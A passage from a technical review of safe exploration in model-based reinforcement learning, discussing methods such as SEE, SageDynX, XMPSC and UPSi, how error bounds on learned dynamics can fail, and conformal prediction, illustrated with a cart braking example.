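Deleting impossible next states is harder. The program should keep a candidate next state only if it belongs to some complete model, which assigns one next state to every pair on the grid so that all of them together satisfy the Lipschitz bound. Yang and colleagues show that checking this amounts to the NP-hard problem of finding a *clique*, a group of points in a network that are all connected to each other.

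SEE uses a weaker test than the exact method. It deletes a next state if some other pair has no possible next state compatible with it. This can keep a next state that is compatible with one at pair B and one at pair C, even though those two conflict with each other. The test never deletes a next state that the exact method would keep, so it preserves safety, but the zone may end up smaller than it could be. The computing time is at most proportional to the cube of the total number of possible transitions. For a system with two state variables and one action, doubling the grid resolution in each direction raises this limit at least 512-fold.

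### Why the learner must be able to generalise

Yang and colleagues prove that expansion needs some form of continuity. The key step is that an update can enlarge the zone only by ruling out a possible next state for at least one of the new state-action pairs, since otherwise the zone could have included them already. The learner has no data on that pair, so it must have inferred this from data collected elsewhere.

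Knowledge of a system's structure can justify predictions about unvisited states, as a Lipschitz bound does. In the cart example, the learner could raise its speed limit without assuming anything about friction at higher speeds because it assumed that friction depends only on speed. It measured the friction at 1.70 m/s with 0.9 m of rail left, then relied on the same value at 1.70 m/s with only 0.72 m left, a state it had never been in. If the rail might have rusty or oily patches, the learner could not reuse that measurement, and it would need a further assumption to raise the speed limit.

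### How SEE performed

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems with discrete states and actions: a double integrator, which behaves like a frictionless cart, a pendulum, and a unicycle that had to avoid a rectangular obstacle. They compared the final zone with the largest feasible zone under the true dynamics. SEE violated no constraints in these tasks, but the size of the zone depended heavily on the assumed Lipschitz constant.

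| System | Assumed Lipschitz constant | Rounds | Share of the largest zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | 1.73 (true value) | 8 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 1.90 | 10 | 100% |
| Double integrator | 2.00 | 2 | 1.1% |
| Double integrator | 2.50 | 1 | 0.8% |
| Pendulum | 3.00 | 14 | 52% |
| Pendulum | 4.00 | 1 | 8.6% |
| Unicycle | 3.00 | 10 | 96% |

Overestimating the constant by 10 per cent, at 1.90, only slowed exploration of the double integrator, but overestimating it by 16 per cent, at 2.00, almost stopped it. The drop is probably so sudden because the states are whole numbers. A constant of 2.00 allows the next states of neighbouring pairs to lie two grid points apart in a straight line, but 1.90 does not.

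Exploration similarly depended on a minimum amount of starting knowledge. In the double integrator's standard setting, the learner knew the exact dynamics within two grid points of rest, and SEE found the whole zone. When that radius was one point, SEE found 0.44 per cent of the zone, and with no such region it found 0.04 per cent. The first measurements have to rule out enough outcomes to enlarge the zone, or the next round will have no new data.

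The pendulum's zone stopped at 52 per cent either because the equilibrium itself is smaller than the true zone or because the approximate test kept too many impossible outcomes. The experiments don't distinguish between these explanations. The double integrator reached the full zone even though its model was still uncertain outside that zone.

These conditions favoured learning because the dynamics were deterministic, the learner observed the next state exactly, and it could begin a trial in any state. When the true Lipschitz constant is unknown, Yang and colleagues advise starting with an overestimate and lowering it until exploration makes progress, without going below the true value, but a learner has no certain way to tell when the estimate is too low.

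### Safe under every model, informative under one

SEE can try every pair in its zone because each trial can start anywhere. A learner that runs continuously has to steer to each place it needs to measure using the uncertain dynamics it is still learning, so it may miss.

Prajapat and colleagues solve this problem with the exploration method behind SageDynX. Each plan must satisfy the constraints and end in the safe set under *every* plausible model. It must also pass through a poorly known state and action under *at least one* plausible model.

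Suppose the cart's learner has measured friction only up to 1.5 m/s. It finds a plan that is safe for every plausible friction curve and would reach 1.8 m/s if friction were low. If the cart reaches 1.8 m/s, the learner gets a measurement there. If the cart reaches only 1.6 m/s, the learner still learns that friction along the way was higher than the low curve predicted.

Planning for the least informative outcome would work less well. Prajapat and colleagues point out that an earlier method did this, and that the new information it guarantees can shrink as the system becomes more uncertain, which is when the learner most needs data.

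### How uncertain a target has to be

The argument works only if the target is uncertain enough. Let w be the full width of the model's error band, which is 2βσ. The learner wants at least one measurement where w is no smaller than a threshold e_c. Because it may miss its target, it has to plan for a place where w is at least a larger value e_d:

e_d = e_c + L_w S (e_c + noise)

S = 1 + L + L² + … + Lᴺ⁻¹

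Here N is the number of steps in the plan, L limits how fast the dynamics can amplify a deviation, and L_w limits how fast w can change from one state to the next. The noise term is a hard limit on the disturbance at each step. If the model is accurate to within e_c along the real path, the planned and real paths can differ by at most S(e_c + noise), so w can differ between them by at most L_w times that distance. If w is e_d at the target, it must therefore have been at least e_c somewhere on the real path.

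For L = 1.1, a plan of 20 steps, L_w = 0.1 and no noise, S is about 57 and e_d is about 6.7 e_c. The formal proof in the appendix by Prajapat and colleagues requires a larger S, with L + L_w in place of L in the sum, because it evaluates the model's error on the planned path, where the uncertainty may be greater than on the real one. S is then about 187 in this example, and e_d is about 19.7 e_c. The learner may therefore have to stop exploring while the error band at some reachable places is still almost 20 times as wide as the threshold for a useful measurement.

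Noise sets a limit that more data cannot remove. Even if e_c is close to zero, the proved version requires e_d to be at least 18.7 times the noise limit in this example.

Feedback that shrinks deviations helps a great deal. With L = 0.8 instead of 1.1, e_d falls from 19.7 to 1.9 times e_c.

The guarantee for the final result is looser still. Under it, the method certifies safe policies that keep a margin ε from every limit, provided they connect to policies it has already certified. Without noise, and with policies that do not amplify deviations, ε has to be more than about 14,700 times e_c when L is 1.1, and about 66 times e_c when L is 0.8. To certify policies that stay 10 cm from the stop when L is 1.1, e_c would have to be less than a hundredth of a millimetre. The theorem shows that complete exploration is possible in principle, but its constants are too conservative for choosing thresholds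 in practice.

### Why exploration finishes in finite time

Each plan yields at least one measurement where w is e_c or more, and such a measurement always carries some information. If the total information available is limited, the learner can make only a limited number of these plans.

For example, suppose e_c is 0.1, β is 3 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1. A width of 0.1 corresponds to a model standard deviation of about 0.017, and a measurement at that width adds at least 0.0137 to the information gain. If all possible data could add at most 50, the learner would run out of informative plans after about 3,650 of them.

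The available information actually grows as the learner collects more data, and so does β. Prajapat and colleagues therefore assume that β²γ grows more slowly than the number of plans, where γ is the most information that the data could carry. This holds for the usual kernels on a bounded region. The number of plans is then at most the largest n for which

n / (β²γ) ≤ C / e_c²

C = 8N / ln(1 + N/λ²)

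Here β and γ are the values after n plans. Since e_c appears squared, halving it allows at least four times as many plans. The theorem uses looser inequalities than the count above, so its limit is much higher for the same numbers. With probability at least 1 − δ, the system also satisfies its constraints throughout. The proof assumes that, under every plausible model, the system can be moved between any two states of the safe set within a fixed time.

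### Exploring everywhere or only where the task needs it

A learner may not need most of this knowledge. If the cart carries a fragile load and must stay below 1 m/s, measuring friction at 1.8 m/s wastes time.

SageDynX compares two values to determine when to stop. The optimistic value is the highest reward that any policy could earn safely if the most favourable plausible model were true. The pessimistic value is the highest reward that the learner can guarantee with a policy that is safe under all plausible models. SageDynX calculates the pessimistic value by subtracting an allowance for the model's uncertainty along the predicted path.

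If the optimistic value is 100 and the pessimistic value is 97, further exploration can improve the reward by at most 3. A learner with a tolerance of 5 can stop, even if much of the rest of the system is still uncertain. If the gap were larger than the tolerance, the learner would plan another safe and informative trajectory, preferably close to the path from the optimistic calculation.

In the worst case, the task depends on everything the learner can safely reach, so the time limit is the same as for exploring everywhere. The guarantee of near-optimal reward also requires the dynamics inside the safe set to be known to within e_c from the start. ActSafe and SOOPER reward uncertainty directly and SBSRL requires a minimum amount of it, whereas SageDynX stops exploring once learning more could no longer improve the reward by a worthwhile amount.

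In the drone and car simulations by Prajapat and colleagues, each run with ten random seeds, SageDynX strayed from the best path at first while it gathered data, but soon came close to it. In total, it deviated about a tenth as much as the two-stage method, which explored for the first 500 steps with the drone and 1,000 with the car before pursuing the task.

The exact ratio means little because the two-stage method's deviation during the fixed exploration phase is counted in full, so a shorter phase or a longer run could have narrowed the gap. The result supports learning during the task when the system has to perform well from the beginning. A learner that will later face many different tasks could still benefit from exploring everywhere first.

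In another test, a pendulum had to swing towards a target without exceeding a speed limit. The version that never updated its model avoided high speeds, because its predictions did not rule out breaking the limit. As SageDynX gathered data, it moved the pendulum more like a controller given the true dynamics would.

### Safe regions that stay out of reach

Some safe regions cannot be reached safely. Suppose workers occupy the middle of the cart's rail, so the cart must never enter that stretch. Both ends of the rail are safe, but the cart cannot get from one to the other, even with a perfect model. Yang and colleagues note that the largest feasible zone can consist of several separate parts. Exploration normally grows outwards from its starting zone, so someone would have to restart it in another part to explore there.

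The requirement to return to the safe set also rules out some places that are safe. Suppose a rover could drive down into a valley and stay there safely forever, but could not climb back out. If its safe set lies at the top, the rover cannot enter the valley, however well it knows the slope, unless the engineers add the valley to the safe set.

Separate groups of *policies* are a different problem, as with the car that can pass an obstacle on either side but has no safe policy in between. An accurate model would help, because the learner could certify passing on the right without trying the policies in between. But it may never get that model. If the road surface on the right is unknown and hard to predict from data collected on the left, the learner cannot collect the data needed to show that the right side is safe.

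Prajapat and colleagues therefore limit their guarantee to policies that the learner can reach from already certified ones along a continuous path of safe policies. A learner may find other safe policies if its model happens to generalise well enough, but no general method can promise this without risking unsafe policies. An engineer can sometimes help the learner reach a disconnected set of safe policies by providing data from that set, for instance from a human driver.

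### Accurate where it matters

Exploration depends on the model's accuracy at particular states, so a low average error can be misleading. Suppose one model overestimates the cart's braking by only 0.02 m/s² at speeds below 1.5 m/s, which make up 95 per cent of the test data, but by 0.5 m/s² above that speed. Another overestimates it by 0.1 m/s² at every speed. The first model has the lower average error on the test data, 0.044 m/s² compared with 0.1 m/s², but its error above 1.5 m/s is five times as large.

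| Model | Average error | Predicted stopping distance from 2 m/s | True distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate only at low speeds | 0.044 m/s² | 0.91 m | 1.00 m |
| Same error at all speeds | 0.10 m/s² | 0.95 m | 1.00 m |

One model's average error is less than half the other's, but it is wrong about the stopping distance by 9 cm, almost twice as much as the other model. Most of the test data comes from slow driving, but whether the cart hits the stop depends on how it moves at high speed.

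Researchers in model-based reinforcement learning call a related problem *objective mismatch*. *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that the model is trained to predict accurately, but the controller uses it to maximise reward, and better prediction does not necessarily lead to more reward. Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023) survey later research in *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* and report that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the resulting actions.

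The planner can make the problem worse by exploiting the model's errors. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) warns that a learner may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. In the cart example, the model that is accurate only at low speeds predicts very strong brakes at high speeds. A planner set to reach the far end quickly will therefore choose high speeds, where the error is largest. Conversely, a learner with a poor model may act in ways that never expose the model's errors. The paper proposes training the model and the policy together on a single objective, a lower bound on the expected reward.

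That remedy concerns reward, but satisfying a constraint requires an error bound that holds at each state a plan might visit. The calibrated bounds in SafeMPC and SageDynX meet this requirement because they limit the error at each input, not just the average error.

Information gain, however, adds up what the learner finds out wherever it measures. In the pendulum experiment by Koller and colleagues, a measurement far from any dangerous state could raise the information gain as much as one at the angle where the motor can no longer stop a fall. The experiment did not measure how much of the safe region the learner could certify afterwards. For the cart, ten precise measurements at low speed might raise the information gain more than a single rough one at 1.8 m/s, but the learner needs the rough one to find out how late it can brake at that speed.

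## When the model's stated uncertainty is wrong

To brake later, the cart's learner has to rely on an error bound at speeds it has barely tried. Every guarantee so far assumes that the true value lies within such bounds. If the bound at 2 m/s is too narrow, a plan can pass every check and the cart can still hit the stop.

### Where a Gaussian process bound can fail

The theorem used to set β for a Gaussian process (GP) requires B, an upper limit on the unknown function's complexity. Koller and colleagues note that reliable bounds are impossible for arbitrary functions. Dubied and colleagues add that it is hard to find a value of B that is both rigorous and not too cautious. In practice, they say, a user can estimate a lower limit for B from data and add a margin.

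A lower limit is all that data can give. Suppose the learner measures the unknown part of the friction at two speeds, with negligible noise, and gets the values a and b. If the kernel assigns the two speeds a correlation of ρ, the simplest function through both points has complexity

C = √((a² − 2ρab + b²)/(1 − ρ²))

The kernel used for the cart has a prior standard deviation of 1 and a length scale of 0.5 m/s, so the correlation between the friction at 0.5 m/s and at 0.7 m/s is 0.92. Friction values of 0.2 and 0.5 at these speeds give C = 0.84, so B must be at least 0.84. But the real function may have a bump of height 3 at 2 m/s. If the bump has the same shape as the kernel, it changes the friction by only 0.03 at 0.5 m/s and 0.10 at 0.7 m/s, which measurement noise of 0.1 would hide. The model's standard deviation at 2 m/s is still about 1, so β = 2 allows an error of 2 where the real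 error is about 3.

A wrong kernel causes similar problems. After one measurement at 0.5 m/s, the standard deviation at 1.1 m/s is 0.87 with a length scale of 0.5 m/s, but only 0.31 with a length scale of 2 m/s. If the shorter scale is correct but the learner assumes the longer one, its error band is almost three times too narrow. Users often fit the length scale to the data they have, and if friction hardly varies at low speeds, fitting to low-speed data will produce a long length scale.

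The theorem also assumes that the noise averages out to zero. Suppose a faulty sensor always reads the friction 0.1 too high. After one measurement, the band extends about 0.4 on each side of the mean and contains the truth. After 100 measurements at the same speed, the standard deviation is 0.01. Even with the proved β (4.9 here for B = 1), the band then extends only 0.05 on each side, less than the sensor's error of 0.1, so it no longer contains the truth.

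### What a fixed beta covers

Experiments often use a fixed β instead of the one for which the guarantee was proved. SafeMPC uses 2, and the quadrotor simulation by Dubied and colleagues uses 3. In the cart-pole runs, each version of SafeMPC's model had to be right at 100 inputs. If the errors were Gaussian and independent, the chance that all 100 stayed within 2 standard deviations would be about 1 per cent. With β = 3 it would be 76 per cent. Errors at neighbouring inputs are strongly correlated, so the real chances are higher, but a fixed β does not guarantee any particular probability.

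SafeMPC still had no crashes in 48 rollouts, probably because its ellipsoids add slack at every step, which can make up for a β that is too small. Methods with tighter predicted sets have less slack, so a β that worked for SafeMPC may be too small for them.

### How a planner finds the model's errors

Even random model errors become dangerous when a planner can choose among many plans. Suppose it considers 100 plans, each of which would carry the cart 10 cm past the stop, and the model's error in the stopping position has a standard deviation of 5 cm. Any one plan then has a 2.3 per cent chance of looking safe. If the errors are independent, there is a 90 per cent chance that at least one plan looks safe, and the planner will choose it. Researchers call this *model exploitation*. In practice, similar plans have correlated errors, which weakens the effect, but a solver can also search far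 more than 100 plans.

If an error bound holds at every input at once, no plan can have an error outside it. Ensembles don't provide such a bound. Five networks trained on runs below 1 m/s may all extend the same trend to higher speeds and predict that full braking slows the cart at between 1.95 and 2.05 m/s². If the brakes fade at high speed and the true figure is 1.6 m/s², all five networks are wrong even though they agree closely. The lowest prediction gives a stopping distance of 1.03 m from 2 m/s, but the cart needs 1.25 m.

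### XMPSC: a plan that all five networks accept

*Reinforcement Learning with Ensemble Model Predictive Safety Certification* (Gronauer, Haider and colleagues, 2024) describes a predictive safety filter built on an ensemble of five networks. The method, XMPSC, computes a separate series of ellipsoids from each network's predicted mean and variance. A single sequence of actions must keep all five series within the constraints and bring them into the *terminal set*, the region where every plan has to end. If the filter finds no such sequence, it follows its previous plan.

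The safety argument assumes that the real state always lies inside one of the five ellipsoids, or at least between them. Gronauer and colleagues say that assuming the model is accurate is very strong, since a model can only be a good approximation where there are data.

The way the terminal set grows can make a model error worse. XMPSC draws the smallest convex region around all the states from which it has found a plan. If the model wrongly approves a plan from an unsafe state, that state can enter the terminal set, and later plans may end there. The region also includes states in between that the filter never checked. To reduce the risk of exploitation, XMPSC uses the region from an earlier round of training as the terminal set.

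The group tested XMPSC on four simulated tasks, starting with 8,000 steps of data from a safe but poorly performing controller. XMPSC generally had far fewer violations than five other safe learning methods, although one of them did about as well on a drone. Adding a rough physical model with parameters 20 per cent off reduced the violations about tenfold. On a pendulum, XMPSC also had fewer violations with larger ensembles.

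The filter failed to find a plan in 0 to 2 per cent of steps, depending on the settings, but in the worst case on a two-jointed arm it failed in about 39 per cent. After enough consecutive failures, it replaced the hard constraints with large penalties.

### UPSi: staying where the networks agree

*Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) argues that XMPSC fails often because nothing stops it from exploiting the model in regions where the networks are uncertain. The paper's filter, UPSi, adds a constraint that keeps plans out of those regions.

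UPSi begins by separating the two kinds of uncertainty. For one state variable, let network i predict a mean mᵢ and a variance vᵢ. Then

V = 1 / average of (1/vᵢ)

m = V × average of (mᵢ/vᵢ)

D = average of (mᵢ − m)²

V estimates the aleatoric variance, m is a mean that gives more weight to the networks with smaller variances, and D estimates the epistemic variance. The certainty ratio is

V / (V + D)

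The ratio is close to 1 when the networks agree and close to 0 when their disagreement is much larger than the noise. Infoprop, a rollout method from the same research group, uses it to determine how much a sampled prediction can be trusted.

The five networks that predict braking of 1.7, 1.9, 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 m/s² have a disagreement of D = 0.058. If the braking varies randomly with a standard deviation of 0.5 m/s², V is 0.25 and the ratio is 0.81. If the standard deviation is 0.1 m/s², the same disagreement gives a ratio of 0.15. The ratio therefore measures ignorance relative to noise, and in a system with almost no noise, even a slight disagreement gives a low value.

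UPSi averages the ratio over all state variables and requires the average to reach 0.7 for a cart-pole and 0.9 for a pendulum and a drone. For a single variable, a threshold of 0.9 permits disagreement of up to a third of the noise's standard deviation, and 0.7 permits up to 65 per cent. The average can also hide a poorly known variable. Ratios of 0.95 for position and 0.5 for speed average 0.725, which passes a threshold of 0.7.

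Frauenknecht and colleagues use the term *certain set* for the states and actions whose ratio meets the threshold. The whole predicted range of states, with the actions the controller might take there, must stay inside this set. Their method ensures this by requiring the ratio at the centre of the range to exceed the threshold by a margin. For example, if the ratio can fall by at most 0.2 per unit of distance and the range extends 0.5 units from its centre, the ratio at the centre must be at least 0.1 above the threshold.

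### What the predicted sets leave out

UPSi's predicted sets are ellipsoids, as in SafeMPC. The covariance grows by the rule

S′ = F S Fᵀ + V

where F contains the slopes of the averaged model, including the effect of feedback, and V is now a matrix with the aleatoric variances on its diagonal. The method then enlarges S′ to cover the curvature of the dynamics and changes in the noise level. Unlike SafeMPC, UPSi assumes that the noise has a hard limit, and it scales the ellipsoids to contain every outcome within this limit.

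D does not appear in this rule. UPSi leaves out the epistemic variance because it assumes that the averaged prediction has no bias inside the certain set. Suppose instead that the prediction is wrong in the same direction at every step by 65 per cent of the noise's standard deviation, which is the most disagreement that a threshold of 0.7 permits for one variable. If old errors neither grow nor shrink, the total error after 15 steps is 9.8 noise standard deviations. With the cart-pole settings, the predicted set would extend about 12 of these standard deviations by then, so the bias would use up most of the margin.

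The certainty ratio cannot detect an error that all the networks share. In the example of the fading brakes, the networks agree almost perfectly, and if the noise is larger than their slight disagreement, the ratio is close to 1. UPSi keeps the planner away from visible disagreement, where the planner can most easily exploit the model's errors, but it still relies on the assumption that agreement means accuracy.

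### How the terminal set grows

UPSi's terminal set starts as the region that a known initial controller keeps safe. After each episode, it adds the predicted sets of every plan that satisfied all the conditions. A state in one of these sets is safe because the rest of that plan leads from there to the old terminal set.

The cart's backup controller worked only below 0.5 m/s, which limited a learner with five-step plans to 1.3 m/s. If the terminal set grows to include states at 1.3 m/s with enough room ahead, the learner can brake for five more steps, which raises the limit to 2.1 m/s.

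The argument requires that the model never get worse, meaning that the certain set never shrinks and the noise estimates never rise or fall below the true values. Retraining a neural network on more data does not ensure this. Frauenknecht and colleagues prove that the predicted sets contain the real state under all their assumptions. With two further assumptions, they prove that a plan exists at every step if one exists at the start.

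### How UPSi performed

The group tested the predicted sets by simulating a cart-pole 100,000 times from the same starting state. The sets consistently contained the simulated trajectories. Even a simpler version that ignored the curvature of the dynamics contained the vast majority.

The test conditions were favourable. The networks had trained on 30,000 rollouts, and the group assumed that the noise limit and smoothness constants were known and that the model was inside its certain set. The result therefore supports the calculation of the sets, but a learner at the start of exploration has a much worse model.

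The group also used UPSi during learning, on a pendulum, a cart-pole and a drone with 12 state variables. A standard algorithm trained the policy on short rollouts through the ensemble, and the filter corrected the policy's actions. UPSi had fewer constraint violations than XMPSC on all three tasks, most clearly on the cart-pole and the drone, and earned similar rewards. The table gives other measurements from these runs, with ranges from the lowest to the highest value across random seeds.

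| Measurement | Filter | Pendulum | Cart-pole | Drone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps with no plan found | UPSi | 0.04% | 0.75% | 0.42% |
| | XMPSC | 0.56% | 7.15% | 0.65% |
| Actions changed in evaluation | UPSi | 11–52% | 46–96% | 81–100% |
| | XMPSC | 0–50% | 0–80% | 0–39% |
| Solver time per step | UPSi | 0.04–0.10 s | 0.27–1.68 s | 10.0–25.8 s |
| | XMPSC | 0.25–0.96 s | 0.41–9.05 s | 4.7–37.2 s |

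UPSi changed more actions than XMPSC and still found a plan more often, which helps explain why it had fewer violations. Many of the changes may have been small, because the filter alters each action as little as it can.

These training runs used a simplified version of UPSi that lacks the guarantee. The group set all smoothness constants to zero, left out the feedback controller, and checked the certainty ratio only at the centre of each predicted set. The solver could also violate constraints, subject to a large penalty. Frauenknecht and colleagues state that such simplifications break the formal guarantee.

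They also replaced the noise limit with a chosen share of the predicted probability, which was 70 per cent for the pendulum, 95 for the cart-pole and 40 for the drone. The drone's 40 per cent is stricter than the pendulum's 70. In 12 dimensions, an ellipsoid containing 40 per cent of the probability extends 3.2 standard deviations in every direction, which is also the margin for a single limit on the roll angle. In two dimensions, the pendulum's 70 per cent gives a margin of only 1.6 standard deviations, or a risk of about 6 per cent per limit and step if the Gaussian is right.

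The terminal set was also an approximation, and the initial controller might not work everywhere inside it. When the stored plan ran out, the system therefore carried out the learner's own action without correction instead of falling back on that controller.

The solver is too slow for most real systems. On the pendulum it could compute up to 25 actions a second, but on the drone each action took 10 to 26 seconds. Frauenknecht and colleagues call this the main limitation of their approach.

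### Measuring the error on held-out runs

*Conformal prediction* sets the error bound from the size of the model's errors on real runs held out from training. It makes no assumption about the kernel or the networks.

Suppose the cart carries out 19 braking plans. For each run, the engineers record the largest gap between the predicted and the actual position at any step. In order of size, the gaps in centimetres are

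1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 9

For a failure probability of δ and n runs, the error radius is the k-th smallest gap, where k is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With n = 19 and δ = 0.1, k is 20 × 0.9 = 18, so the radius is 6 cm. If the planner keeps 6 cm free around the predicted trajectory at every step, the real trajectory stays within that margin with a probability of at least 90 per cent.

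The proof is that if the next run comes from the same conditions as the first 19, its gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 20. In 18 of the 20 cases, it is no larger than the 18th smallest of the original gaps. Each gap is the largest over a whole run, so the radius covers all steps jointly, even if their errors are correlated.

The engineers can use the same procedure to choose β instead of fixing it in advance. They divide each error by the model's standard deviation at that step and record the largest ratio in each run. If the 18th smallest of these recorded ratios is 3.4, they use β = 3.4. This corrects a model that is overconfident by about the same factor everywhere. If the model is overconfident only at high speeds, this β makes the bounds too wide at low speeds.

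High confidence requires many runs. With δ = 0.05, the radius is the largest of the 19 gaps, 9 cm. The formula requires at least 99 runs for δ = 0.01 and 9,999 for δ = 0.0001. The same increase in confidence raises a GP's theoretical β only slightly, but β also depends on B.

The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration runs. With a set of 19, there is about an 8 per cent chance that the radius is so small that it covers fewer than 80 per cent of future runs. Because the 90 per cent applies to each run, a learner that makes 75 runs will leave the predicted range in up to seven or eight of them on average.

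### When the policy changes

Calibration may not hold during exploration, because the learner does not repeat the conditions under which it calibrated its model. Its new policy visits states where the model's errors may be larger.

The braking model discussed earlier was accurate only at low speeds. When the cart brakes from 1.5 m/s, the predicted stopping distance is wrong by 0.6 cm. If all the calibration runs start at or below this speed, the radius is less than 1 cm, but the error is 9 cm when the cart brakes from 2 m/s. Even at familiar speeds, model exploitation can lead the planner to choose plans with larger prediction errors than the typical calibration run.

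*Robust* conformal prediction allows for a limited change in conditions. If the probability of any event differs by at most 0.05 between the old and new conditions, a radius that covers 95 per cent of runs under the old policy covers at least 90 per cent under the new one. For the cart, this raises the radius from 6 to 9 cm. If the difference could be 0.1 or more, no finite radius would guarantee 90 per cent coverage.

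The method requires a limit on the change as an input. When a policy moves entirely to speeds that no earlier run reached, the change can be as large as 1, and the method offers no protection. A learner can keep the change small by updating its policy gradually and recalibrating after each update, but this requires new calibration runs every time.

If the policies are random and their probabilities are known, the engineers can instead give more weight to the old runs that resemble what the new policy would do. For each step of a run, they divide the new policy's probability of taking the recorded action by the old policy's, then multiply these ratios to get the run's weight. The unknown dynamics are the same under both policies, so they cancel out. But if the new policy is 1.5 times as likely to take the recorded action at each of 20 steps, the weight is about 3,300, so a few runs can dominate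 the result. Reweighting also cannot provide data about actions that the old policy never took.

*Adaptive* conformal prediction makes no assumption about the change and corrects the radius after each run:

new δ = old δ + η × (target − miss)

Here miss is 1 if the run left the predicted range and 0 otherwise, and η sets the speed of correction. With a target of 0.1 and η = 0.05, the cart starts with δ = 0.1 and a radius of 6 cm. After one miss, δ falls to 0.055 and the radius rises to 9 cm. After a second miss in a row, δ is 0.01, and 19 calibration runs are too few to give a finite radius. The learner then has to use its backup controller until δ is large enough to give a finite radius again, which takes eight runs without a miss.

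For any sequence of policies, the share of misses after T runs differs from the target by at most

(0.9 + η)/(η T)

with these starting values. After 75 runs the limit is 0.25, which says little, and after 1,000 runs it is 0.019. The rule controls a long-run frequency and says nothing about any particular run. It also reacts only after a miss, and for a cart near the end of its rail a miss can be a crash.

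### Bounds that involve no probability

Some bounds hold regardless of how the learner chose its data. Dubied and colleagues list bounds for several kinds of noise, and their controller can use any of these bounds in place of βσ. One of them, published by Maddalena and colleagues in 2021, assumes a hard limit on the noise in each measurement.

The method keeps every function that fits the assumptions. Suppose each friction reading is wrong by at most 0.1. A reading of 0.42 places the friction between 0.32 and 0.52, and a reading of 0.58 at the same speed places it between 0.48 and 0.68. Together, the readings place it between 0.48 and 0.52. The bound uses the complexity limit B to extend such ranges to other speeds. A program can find the highest and lowest possible friction at a given speed by solving a convex optimisation problem.

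This bound also works with the faulty sensor. If the true friction is 0.5 and the sensor reads 0.6 a hundred times, the bound gives a range of 0.5 to 0.7, which still includes the true value. However, the noise never averages out. Even with a good sensor, the range becomes narrow only when readings happen to fall near opposite ends of the noise limit. If the error in even one reading exceeds the assumed limit, the range may exclude the true value.

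A new policy does not invalidate such a bound, as it can with conformal prediction, because the bound covers every input and does not depend on how often the learner visits it. What it needs instead is a correct kernel and a correct B. In the simplest case, with no noise at all, the bound is

|μ(z) − g(z)| ≤ σ(z) √(B² − C²)

where C is the complexity of the simplest function through the data. With B = 1 and C = 0.84, as for the friction values 0.2 and 0.5, the square root is 0.54. Unlike σ alone, this bound depends on the measured values, so the data can sometimes reveal that B is too small. If the second value were 0.6 instead of 0.5, C would be 1.10, and no function with a complexity of at most 1 could pass through both points. The test catches only what the measurements show, however. It would not reveal the bump at 2 m/s, which hardly affects the friction at the speeds the learner has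 measured.
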